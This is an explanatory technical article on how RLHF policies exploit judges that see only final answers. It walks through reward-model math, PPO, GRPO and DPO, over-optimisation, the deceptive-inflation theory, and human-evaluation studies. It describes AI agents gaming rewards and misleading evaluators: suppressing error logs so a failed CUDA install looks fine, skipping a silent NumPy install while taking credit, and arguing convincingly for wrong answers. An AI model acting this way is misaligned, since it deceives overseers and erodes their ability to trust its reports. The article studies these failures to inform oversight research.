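# Reward model exploitation in RLHF when the judge sees only the final answer

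## How a learned judge rewards a model, and what the judge may not see

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people rate highly. After its first training, a language model predicts likely text, which may not be useful or true. People then compare the model's outputs, developers fit a second model to those comparisons, and a learning algorithm adjusts the first model to raise the second one's score. The language model being trained is the *policy*. The *judge* is whatever scores its outputs, which can be a person, a language model with a grading prompt, or a *reward model*, a network trained on past evaluations to output a number. When an AI system supplies the evaluations, the method is called RLAIF. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, describe RLHF and RLAIF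 as still the predominant way to train models on work whose quality no program can check directly.

Judges make mistakes, and the training algorithm uses mistaken scores in the same way as correct ones. If the judge scores some kinds of wrong answer highly, the policy learns to write more of them. *Judge exploitation* is a rise in the judge's score caused by the judge's errors rather than by more correct answers. How easily it happens depends a good deal on the *judge input*, which is everything the judge is given when it scores an answer.

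### From comparisons to a reward

The best-known version of the recipe is the one that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote model answers to prompts, and ordinary supervised training on those answers gave a starting policy. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. Every ranking breaks down into pairs, each with a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$ for the same prompt $x$. The reward model $r_\theta$ learns from the pairs by minimising

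$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right],$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts a difference in scores into a probability that the labeller prefers the first output. If the preferred output scores two points higher, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is small, about 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and the update pushes the two scores towards the labeller's order.

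The loss depends only on the difference between two outputs' scores, so adding ten points to every score leaves it unchanged. No particular score therefore means "true"; the scores order outputs as a labeller would probably rank them. The labellers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%.

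In the last step the policy writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards the high scorers. The quantity it maximises usually contains a second term:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current policy gives to the output, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting policy. The logarithm is positive when training has made an output more probable. An output that has become ten times as probable loses $\beta \log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$, points of reward. The logarithm's average over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its start, so the whole term is called the KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues added it to limit over-optimisation of the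 reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) suggests that it may work because the reward model is accurate only on outputs like those it learned from, and the penalty keeps the policy near them. The penalty does not depend on whether an output is true, so a fluent wrong answer that the starting policy already gives with high probability receives almost no penalty.

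### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Three algorithms recur in the experiments on judge exploitation. The oldest, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, who tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Applied to text, it treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as one action and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\right].$$

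The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the slightly older policy that generated the sample. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the outcome was than a separate network, the value model, predicted. Maximizing the product of the two makes tokens from better-than-expected outputs more probable. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the clip removes any further gain once the probability of a token with positive advantage has risen by 20%, or that of a token with negative advantage has fallen by 20%. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped products, an update that makes a negative-advantage token 50% more probable still lowers the objective by the full amount. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this clip and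 −0.39 with neither clip nor penalty.

The clip and the KL penalty are easy to confuse. The clip limits how far the policy moves from a recent copy of itself in one round of updates. The KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy's total distance from the starting policy grows.

PPO's value model is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, replaced it with a comparison among samples, in an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to one question (64 in the DeepSeek runs), the judge scores them all, and each answer's advantage is

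$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss. Some users drop the penalty; Liu and colleagues trained without it by default because they saw no benefit.

Suppose a judge can only accept or reject answers, and it accepts two out of eight. Each accepted answer gets an advantage of about +1.7, whether it is right or wrong, and each rejected one gets about −0.6. If the judge accepts only one of the eight, that answer's advantage is about +2.6. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that questions on which scores barely vary can be the hardest ones, where the few samples that find the correct answer carry a strong training signal. With a fallible judge, however, the one accepted answer may be a wrong answer that fooled the judge, and it gets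 the same +2.6.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, does without both the reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward has a known form: $\pi(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $s(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, a score computed from the policy's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the pairwise loss that extra term cancels, leaving a loss on the policy itself:

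$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

Training with DPO then needs only pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. The judge still influences training by choosing which output is preferred. If it prefers a wrong answer to a right one, DPO raises the wrong answer's probability relative to the right one's.

### Correctness, approval and the training score

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities that the word "reward" can refer to. Correctness is whether the answer is right. Human approval is whether a person, usually short of time, thinks it is right. The training score is the number that the algorithm maximises, normally the output of a reward model that imitates human approval. Only the training score changes the policy. Producing it takes little computation, whereas people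 cannot check every sample in a training run, and hiring experts without time limits is more expensive still.

People tend to approve of assertive answers and long ones, so a reward model fitted to their verdicts favours them too, and passes this bias on to the policy. A policy may also exploit a flaw in the training score that human judgement doesn't share. Wen and colleagues cite a summarisation model trained on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap, which produced barely readable summaries. Readers would reject those summaries, which limits the harm. The problem is worse when the training score and human approval both rise but correctness doesn't, because people who look at the outputs won't notice. To detect this, experimenters need a *gold label*, an independent record of whether each answer is correct, which the judge cannot access.

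### What the judge may lack

Task evidence is whatever the answer is about, such as the passage behind a reading question or the scene in front of a camera. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case of missing evidence. In this joint work with DeepMind, people watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one. A simulated robot meant to grasp an object learned instead to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping. The clips were genuine but did not convey enough depth for the evaluators. The researchers fixed this by drawing thick white lines into the scene so that people could judge distance. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove conditions under which RLHF with such partial views is guaranteed to produce policies that deceptively inflate their performance, overjustify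 their behaviour to impress the evaluators, or do both.

A judge may have the evidence without using it. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, the evaluators had the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, but only three minutes to decide.

A *reference-free* judge has no answer key, even though it may have all the evidence needed to work out the answer. School arithmetic is the clearest case, because the question contains every number needed. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) gives an example from a training run with a policy of 1.5 billion parameters. The last step of the problem is to add 5, 8 and 28. The policy wrote 31, and the judge, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, accepted it. A judge with the reference answer, 41, would only have had to compare two numbers.

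The third thing the judge may not see is the policy's *hidden reasoning*. Many current models write a long chain of thought before the *visible answer*, and in many training set-ups the judge receives only that answer. The hidden part may show that the policy guessed, or that it settled on an option first and looked for support afterwards. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) defines a set-up in which the policy produces a reasoning trace and a final answer, but the judge gets only the question and the answer, without the trace or a reference.

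The judge scores any explanation in the visible answer along with the answer itself, so the explanation is not hidden reasoning, even when it looks like reasoning. In the reading experiment, the policy had to name a choice and argue for it, and the evaluators read the argument. A worked solution to a mathematics problem is also visible to the judge. Because these explanations affect the score, training shapes them by their effect on the judge. They may still describe how the policy reached its answer, but the reward does not require that.

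A judge can have any of the three inputs without the others. For example, a judge with an answer key can grade a multiple-choice reply without seeing the passage or the reasoning, and one that reads all of the hidden reasoning may still have no passage to check it against.

### A hundred answers

A policy answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers (its *true-positive rate*) and 30% of the wrong ones (its *false-positive rate*). After training, the policy still gets 50 right and the judge still accepts 90% of those, but the judge now accepts 70% of the wrong ones.

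| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 60 | 50 |
| After training | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 80 | 50 |

The score rose by 20 points and truthfulness did not move. In general, if $a$ is the share of correct answers, the judge's acceptance rate is

$$p = a \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-a)\cdot \text{FPR},$$

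the decomposition that Zhou uses. The *judge–truth gap*, $p - a$, went from 10 points to 30 (it can never exceed the share of wrong answers, here 50). For someone who relies on the judge's approval, matters have become worse: 75% of the accepted answers were right before training, and only 56% afterwards.

The judge need not have changed between the two rows, because its false-positive rate also depends on which wrong answers reach it. Training replaced wrong answers that the judge catches with ones that it misses. The two policies may also fail on different questions, some easier to judge than others, so Wen and colleagues compute the rate only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

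A policy with 83 right answers out of 100 would also have scored about 80 if the judge had kept accepting 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A developer who watches only the training score therefore can't tell whether the policy gave more right answers or the judge's acceptance rates changed.

### Over-optimisation, and how it differs

The early systematic measurement of what happens when a policy pushes too hard against a reward model is that of Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the people and treated its score as the truth. Their "gold" score is thus the opinion of a larger model, not a gold label in the sense of a record of correct answers. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's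 preferences and optimised policies against the small ones. The small model's score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning the curve fits

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}},$$

where $d$ is the distance from the starting policy, $\alpha$ stands for the early gain, and $\beta$ (here a fitted constant, unrelated to the penalty's weight) for the later decline. Larger reward models and more comparisons softened the decline. The KL penalty disappointed: at any given distance the gold score was the same with it or without it, so the penalty worked like stopping the run early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

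Their main explanation for the fall is that the policy starts producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy eventually writes answers whose extra length doesn't make them more useful.

Algorithms without a separate reward model also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula describes DPO and its relatives, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounted for the amount of data. The best achievable true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the KL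 divergence that the developer allows. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, further optimisation brings no gain and risks lowering the true reward. Because the ceiling depends on the logarithm of $M$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by a factor of only about 1.4.

Over-optimisation of this kind happens only once the policy has moved some distance from its starting point. The reward model ranks the starting policy's outputs tolerably well, so the true score rises at first, and problems begin when the policy produces outputs unfamiliar to the reward model. The judge of the hundred answers, by contrast, was accepting 15 wrong ones before any training. The policy can exploit an error like this just by writing more of the wrong answers that already pass. Correctness can then stay flat throughout training, with no early rise and no peak at which to stop. A KL penalty offers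 little protection because these answers are close to what the starting policy already writes.

Gao and colleagues' experiment excludes this second source of trouble because its labels were correct by construction. Human labellers may choose outputs that only appear to match what they want, and the paper gives the example of the robot hand in front of the camera. More comparisons from people watching the same clips would have taught the reward model the same mistake more precisely.

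## A mathematical account of evaluators who see only part of what happened

All judges with missing information share one limit, which follows from what a score is. Let $\tau$ stand for the complete record of an episode: the source text, the hidden reasoning, any commands the policy ran, and the visible answer. Let $O(\tau)$ be the judge input. The score is some function $f$ of that input, so

$$O(\tau_1) = O(\tau_2) \;\Rightarrow\; f(O(\tau_1)) = f(O(\tau_2)).$$

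Suppose a coding assistant reports in two episodes that all tests pass, but it ran the tests in only one. A judge that reads only the report gives both episodes the same reward. Similarly, a judge that cannot see the source passage must give "the treaty dates from 1840" the same score whether the date in the passage is 1840 or 1814. Training on these scores therefore cannot directly favor true reports over false ones.

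Rewarding output that looks good can still favour honest work indirectly, if honest work produces such output more often. But faking may produce it more reliably. Lang and colleagues construct a case with three options, shown here with illustrative numbers. The policy can give up openly (worth 0), fake a success (also worth 0), or make a real attempt, which succeeds nine times in ten (worth 1) and otherwise fails visibly. Real and fake successes look identical, as do giving up and failing. If the judge scores apparent success above visible failure, faking scores highest, because it always looks successful and the real attempt does so only 90% of the time. If the judge scores visible failure higher, giving up scores highest. If the judge scores them equally, all three options tie. However careful the evaluator is, no way of scoring these observations makes the real attempt score higher than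 both alternatives.

### How a cue stops tracking the truth

A judge that can't check an answer has to rely on cues. Suppose half of a policy's answers are right, and that 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones include a quotation. A judge that has learned these rates scores an answer 0.8 if it includes a quotation and 0.2 if it doesn't. The average score is 0.5, which equals the policy's accuracy.

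Answers with quotations score higher, so training makes quotations more common in both wrong and right answers. Once every answer has a quotation, only half of them are right, but the judge still gives each answer 0.8. The average score has risen by 30 points with no change in accuracy. A confident argument can lose its value as evidence of correctness in the same way. A cue stays informative during training only if it is much harder to produce for a wrong answer than for a right one, for instance because the judge checks the quotation against the source.

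The judge in this example was well calibrated for the old policy, but it wrongly keeps the same beliefs when the policy changes. Lang and colleagues prove that the average score equals the true average value if the evaluator knows exactly which policy produced the outputs and reasons perfectly about it. Such an evaluator would lower its score for every quoted answer to 0.5. They call the assumption unrealistic, and a reward model that stays fixed during training falls far short of it. Retraining the judge on fresh outputs would update its beliefs, but it still couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one when both look the same.

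### States, observations and beliefs

Lang and colleagues analyze what a policy learns from such an evaluator, starting from the standard model of reinforcement learning. An environment passes through states $s_0, \dots, s_T$, partly in response to the policy's actions. The full sequence of states is the trajectory $\tau$. Each state has a reward $R(s)$, which represents everything the evaluator cares about, and the trajectory's *return* $G(\tau)$ is the sum of those rewards, with later ones possibly discounted. A policy's true value $J(\pi)$ is its average return.

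The policy sees the states, but the evaluator sees only $O(\tau)$. From this the evaluator forms a belief $B(\tau' \mid o)$, a probability for each trajectory that might lie behind the observation $o$, and values the observation at its expected return:

$$(B\cdot G)(o) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid o)\, G(\tau').$$

Shown two observations, the evaluator prefers the first with probability

$$P(o_1 \succ o_2) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[(B\cdot G)(o_1) - (B\cdot G)(o_2)]\big).$$

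This choice rule, known as Boltzmann rationality, has the same form as the reward model's loss. The constant $\beta$, unrelated to the KL penalty's weight, sets how reliably the evaluator picks the option that seems better.

Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had compared complete trajectories. With unlimited comparisons, the learner can work backwards from the choice frequencies to differences in return. What it recovers, up to a constant, is

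$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = (B\cdot G)(O(\tau)),$$

the return that the evaluator believes in. The policy then maximises the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, written $J_{\text{obs}}$, instead of $J$. The same happens under DPO, which fits the same choices.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The evaluator can be wrong about a trajectory in two directions:

$$E^+(\tau) = \max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) - G(\tau)), \qquad E^-(\tau) = \max(0,\ G(\tau) - G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)).$$

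Lang and colleagues define two failures of a policy $\pi$ relative to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In their theorem, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the truly best policy, whereas in the KL penalty it is the starting policy. $E^+$ is the overestimation error, $E^-$ is the underestimation error, and bars denote averages over a policy's trajectories.

*Deceptive inflation* occurs when $\bar E^+(\pi) > \bar E^+(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. That is, the evaluator overrates $\pi$ by more than it overrates the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and it also gives $\pi$ a higher score. The definition does not require an intention to deceive.

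*Overjustification* occurs when $\bar E^-(\pi) < \bar E^-(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The evaluator underrates the policy less than it underrates the reference policy, but the policy performs worse. The paper compares this to a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. Fifteen minutes would be enough to cover last week's progress, but the student spends the whole hour on it and leaves no time to plan.

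The main theorem assumes that the observation is a deterministic function of the state. Under this assumption, a policy that is optimal for $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not for $J$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, relative to a policy that is optimal for $J$ but not for $J_{\text{obs}}$.

The proof is short. For any trajectory, $E^+ - E^-$ equals $G_{\text{obs}} - G$, since one of the two errors is always zero. Averaging gives, for any policy,

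$$\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

Moving from the truly best policy to the one that RLHF selects raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ increases. This can happen only if overestimation grows or underestimation shrinks. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) restates the result in terms of the evaluation error, $J_{\text{obs}} - J$. A worse policy can look optimal only if this error increases enough to offset the loss in true return.

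If an answer's true value is 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, and the judge's score is 1 when it accepts the answer and 0 when it rejects it, then $\bar E^+$ is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and $\bar E^-$ is the share that are right but rejected. The judge–truth gap is $\bar E^+ - \bar E^-$. In the example of the hundred answers, the judge rejected five right answers both before and after training, so the gap widened entirely through overestimation.

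### Hiding an error message

In the paper's main example, an agent installs software while an evaluator reads the log. The agent has to install a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the CUDA installation then fails, the log shows nothing about CUDA, just as if the agent had stopped after the driver. Hiding a failure subtracts 1 more point because the evaluator dislikes it.

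Let $p$ be the chance that the CUDA installation succeeds, and $p_{\text{hide}}$ the probability that the evaluator, on seeing a log with only the driver in it, assigns to a hidden failure. The paper's formulas give these values for two of the settings it tested:

| After installing the driver | True value ($p=0.5$, $p_{\text{hide}}=0.5$) | Observed value | True value ($p=0.1$, $p_{\text{hide}}=0.9$) | Observed value |
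|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.86 |

With even odds of success, the best policy tries the installation and logs any errors. A logged failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4, and the evaluator sees that. A hidden failure is worth −5, but the evaluator sees only the short log and values the outcome at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. Hiding the error therefore lowers a failure's true value by one point but raises the evaluator's estimate by two. In this case of deceptive inflation, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, and the evaluator overrates it by 1.5 points on average.

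A more suspicious evaluator would help here, because with these rewards hiding is no longer worthwhile once $p_{\text{hide}}$ exceeds 5/6. In the right-hand half of the table the evaluator is that suspicious, but the installation rarely works, so the best policy is to stop after installing the driver. This leaves a short log, which the evaluator judges to be a probable cover-up and values at −4.4. RLHF then selects a policy that attempts the installation with full logging, even though it will probably fail, because the full log shows that nothing is hidden. This is overjustification, since underestimation falls from 5.4 points to zero while the true value drops from 1 to −2.5.

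Whenever $p$ is between 0 and 1/3, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the right policy. Hiding errors always scores higher than stopping, because stopping always produces the ambiguous log, while hiding produces it only after a failure and otherwise produces a log that shows a successful installation.

One policy can show both failures. In the paper's other example, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, which produces no message when it installs successfully. A trusting evaluator reads silence as success, so the trained agent skips NumPy and gets credit for installing it. This is deceptive inflation. The policy also meets the definition of overjustification, because the evaluator sometimes underrated the honest silent installation but never underrates the agent that skips it. The term can mislead here, since the agent hasn't justified anything in the ordinary sense.

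Lang and colleagues checked the predictions in simulation by training a reward function on the exact choice probabilities of an artificial evaluator, then computing the best policy for that reward function. The policy switched between hiding and logging errors exactly where the theory predicted, though four settings in the NumPy example departed from the prediction. These tests confirm the algebra in worlds with about seven states, but they don't estimate how often a language model would find such a trick.

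### From optimal policies to a training run

The theorem compares two optimal policies, but a PPO run may not reach either. The run starts from a particular language model, usually trains with a KL penalty, and samples a limited number of outputs within a fixed budget, so it may never sample the trick that would score highest. The theory also leaves out the errors that a real reward model adds to the evaluator's, which are the kind that Gao and colleagues measured.

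The identity behind the proof needs weaker assumptions, since it holds for any two policies, however they were produced. If a later checkpoint has a higher observed value and a lower true value than an earlier one, it must show at least one of the two failures relative to the earlier one. If accuracy stays flat while acceptance rises, the judge must be accepting more wrong answers, rejecting fewer right ones, or both. The reading experiment by Wen and colleagues is a real example of this, although its evaluators had the text and lacked only the time to read it properly.

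Lang and colleagues acknowledge that Boltzmann rationality isn't realistic either. They consider it an optimistic assumption and expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad. The three-option case supports this expectation because it requires no assumption about how the evaluator chooses between two observations.

A more awkward assumption for language models is that observations depend only on the state of the environment, not directly on what the agent does. The paper sets aside the case of an assistant that manages someone's money and assures them that it is growing. A language model's visible answer is the same kind of assurance, and it is often the only evidence the judge has. The algebra still works if the finished text counts as part of the state, but the belief $B$ then has to describe how people respond to persuasive writing, and the theory takes $B$ as given without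 explaining it.

### When partial feedback is enough

The learner's false assumption that the evaluator saw everything causes part of the problem. In the second half of the paper, the learner no longer makes this assumption and knows the belief matrix $B$ exactly. It can then infer $B \cdot G$ up to a constant from the evaluator's choices, and the question is whether it can also recover $G$.

The answer depends on which changes to $G$ would leave every choice the same. A return function $\tilde G$ fits the feedback exactly when

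$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The kernel, $\ker B$, contains the changes that average to zero under the evaluator's belief for every observation. The image, $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$, contains the return functions that one can build by adding up rewards for single states. Lang and colleagues call the overlap of the two the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, feedback from partial observations determines the return function as well as full observation would.

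Some ambiguity remains in the CUDA example because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, adding 100 points to the reward for success with suppression and subtracting 100 from the reward for success without it would not change the evaluator's choices. A learner that arrived at this reward function would teach the agent to suppress errors, even with a perfect model of the evaluator.

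In the NumPy example, stopping after Python and installing NumPy silently produce the same log, but the ambiguity still vanishes. The other trajectories each have their own log, and feedback on those logs determines the value of stopping after Python. The evaluator's value for the shared log is a known average of the values of the two trajectories, so the value of the silent installation can be found by subtraction.

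The simulations compared ordinary RLHF with a version given $B$, in four settings. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of them, and the informed version found it in three. The informed version failed in the CUDA example with even odds, where it still hid errors. With long odds it succeeded despite the remaining ambiguity, a success that Lang and colleagues attribute to luck. They also describe a case in which using $B$ can do harm. Two poor options look alike to the evaluator, and a good third option looks different. Ordinary RLHF picks the good one, but a learner that models the evaluator may shift value from one poor option to the other until one of them appears best. The feedback can't rule this out, so the learner needs a further principle, such as caution, to choose among the functions that fit it.

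Nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly, so $B$ will contain some error. When there is no ambiguity, a further theorem shows that a small enough error of size $\rho$ in $B$ causes an error of at most $\rho$ times a constant in the inferred return. That constant grows quickly when the observations barely distinguish the trajectories, which makes the guarantee weaker.

The repair also requires the reward model to receive complete trajectories, even though the human evaluator may see only part of each one, because the repaired return function is defined over complete trajectories. Many training set-ups don't provide this access. If the reward model also receives only the visible answer, the argument from identical observations applies to it in full, and modeling the evaluator's beliefs cannot help.

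### Beliefs about features

Because people don't hold probabilities over every possible sequence of states in a computer, Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, model an evaluator's beliefs as judgements about a smaller number of features. A trajectory $\tau$ has true feature strengths $\lambda(\tau)$, but an evaluator who observes $o$ believes the strengths are $\epsilon(o)$. Each feature has a fixed reward, collected in a vector $w$. The true return is the weighted sum $\langle \lambda(\tau), w\rangle$, while the evaluator's feedback is $\langle \epsilon(o), w\rangle$. The model also covers evaluators who see everything but misunderstand it.

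Feedback determines the return if every trajectory's true features are a linear combination of feature sets the evaluator believed in at some point. In one of the paper's examples, an evaluator reviews blocks of code for four features: vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator misses a vulnerability in one block, and no other block appears to have one. The feedback therefore contains no information about vulnerabilities, so a reward function that rewards vulnerabilities can fit it perfectly.

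The ambiguity disappears if we add a block whose vulnerability the evaluator does notice, even though the evaluator still misjudges the earlier block. If the evaluator gives the block that seems clean a 2 and an otherwise identical block with a visible flaw a −8, a vulnerability must be worth −10. A learner that knows what the evaluator believed about each block, and can detect the missed flaw itself, can then correct the first score from 2 to −8. This correction requires the evaluator to notice some instances of a fault, but not all of them.

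Lang and Forré also prove that the learner can replace the evaluator's exact list of features with a richer model, provided that this model can represent every combination of true return and feedback that the evaluator's own model allows and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest using the internal activations of a large language model as the features. The learner would fit a linear reward function using the model's activations on what the evaluator saw, then apply the same function to its activations on the complete trajectory. If the evaluator merely lacks information, this differs from ordinary RLHF only in that the reward model is trained on the evaluator's view instead of the complete trajectory. For a policy with hidden reasoning, the reward model would learn from visible answers and then score the answer and reasoning together.

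If the evaluator also lacks skill, the language model has to reproduce the evaluator's blind spots. Lang and Forré consider prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier and weaker checkpoint, and call this the most speculative part of the proposal. They report no experiments. The theory also has a gap, because its guarantee assumes that evaluators give numerical scores, while RLHF usually collects comparisons. Comparisons determine scores only up to an unknown constant, and with ordinary language-model activations that constant can distort the inferred return.

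## The 2024 reading and programming experiments with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues used 150 hours of human evaluation to measure how often training fools real people, which simulated evaluators can't show. They had people judge a policy's answers before and after RLHF, and compared the verdicts with gold labels. Approval of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, an increase of 24 percentage points, which made people 59% more likely to approve a wrong answer. Their paper, a preprint in September 2024 and an ICLR conference paper in 2025, brought the problem wide attention. Gizmodo's *Human Feedback Makes AI Better at Deceiving Humans, Study Shows* reported the result to general readers but gave the increase as 24 percent instead of 24 percentage points.

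### Two tasks and three training scores

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a collection of long passages with multiple-choice questions. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had chosen the correct answers. Of the four choices for each question, Wen and colleagues kept the correct one and the wrong one that had attracted the most votes. The policy had to pick one of the two and argue for it. The programming problems came from APPS, a set of algorithmic exercises with an average of 34 tests each. A test runs the program on a given input and compares the output with the known answer. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

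Both policies had 7 billion parameters. Meta's Llama-2-7B answered the reading questions after supervised training on 531 examples of answers with arguments. Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote the programs after supervised training on reference solutions to 2,148 problems. PPO then trained each policy against an automatic judge, and human evaluators assessed the results only after that training.

The reading experiment used two reward models, in separate runs. The *task-specific* reward model was trained to predict the verdicts that people, working without a time limit, gave on answers to the reading questions. Each answer came with an argument written by a person or by GPT-4. The *general* reward model was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users submit a prompt and choose the better of two models' replies. Neither reward model received the passage when it scored an argument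 during PPO.

No comparable collection of human verdicts existed for programs, so the researchers designed a reward that imitated the evaluators' habits. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program and avoided complicated inputs. The training reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two simplest APPS tests, meaning the two that the most programs from the starting policy passed, and 0 otherwise. This reward agreed with the evaluators' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other (0.63), and better than full correctness did (0.49). The reward is therefore a fair substitute for a hurried human tester, and it was likely from the start that a policy with a higher training score would win more human approval.

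### The evaluators and their incentives

For reading, the researchers hired 45 people through the freelance site Upwork and kept 35 after a practice round, dropping those who were very inaccurate or who agreed with whatever the model argued. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. They saw the passage, the question, both choices and the policy's argument, and had three minutes to decide. For programming, the researchers started with 20 students of computer science or electronic engineering and ended with 10. These evaluators had 10 minutes per program and could write and run tests. The interface blocked copying to stop them from pasting the code into ChatGPT.

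Each task had 250 questions, which the policy answered before and after training. The evaluators didn't know which version had written an output, and no one saw the same question twice. On 200 of the questions, both versions were right or both were wrong, with a balanced number of each. On the other 50, only one version was right. Wen and colleagues then reweighted the verdicts to match the ordinary mix of questions.

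Evaluators rated their confidence that an output was correct at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and only ratings above 50% counted as approval. The payments discouraged ratings of 50%, or "unsure". In programming, a correct verdict with full confidence earned $9, a wrong one with full confidence earned $1, and "unsure" earned $2. A student with no idea whether a program worked could therefore expect to earn $5 on average by guessing with full confidence. Because of this, Wen and colleagues warn against reading the confidence levels as probabilities.

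### Approval rose and correctness did not

| Training score | Change in approval | Change in correctness | Evaluation errors, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | little or none | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | −1.8 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
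| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | little or none | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Anyone who ran the same human evaluation without gold labels would have reported an improvement of 6 to 14 points.

The reading evaluators judged poorly even before RLHF. They were wrong 41% to 43% of the time with the passage in front of them, while random guessing between two choices would be wrong half the time. After RLHF with the task-specific reward model, they were wrong more than half the time. The experiment therefore concerns people who can barely check the answers in the time they have. Wen and colleagues did not test more or less skilled evaluators.

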